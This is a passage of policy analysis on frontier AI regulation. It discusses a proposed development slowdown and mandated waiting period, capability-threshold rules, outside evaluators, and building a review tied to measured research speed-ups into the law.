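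In a September letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI asked developers to work together to prevent a catastrophe. But Amodei notes that some agreements between competitors to slow down are legally difficult without government support. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when Amodei proposed a slowdown. A slowdown could protect that lead. An agency that sets the length of the wait for every company would answer this objection better than a voluntary promise.

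Other parts of the November plan depend on the forecast to different degrees. Parekh describes a rule that would block training or deployment when a model passes a threshold of ability without matching improvements in safety. Like the waiting period, it would rarely apply during a stall. Outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's would cost money every year, whether or not progress stalled. They would still be useful during a stall, because they could tell the public whether it was real or a company was keeping its best models to itself.

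Chatham House recommends that policymakers state openly when a policy depends on an assumption, and uses continued growth in AI performance as an example. For the waiting period, legislators could write down how much they expect new models to speed up research and require a review after two years. They could repeal the wait if the measured speed-up stayed near a factor of 1.2, since it would then have little effect, and would have a reason to lengthen it if the speed-up approached a factor of 10.
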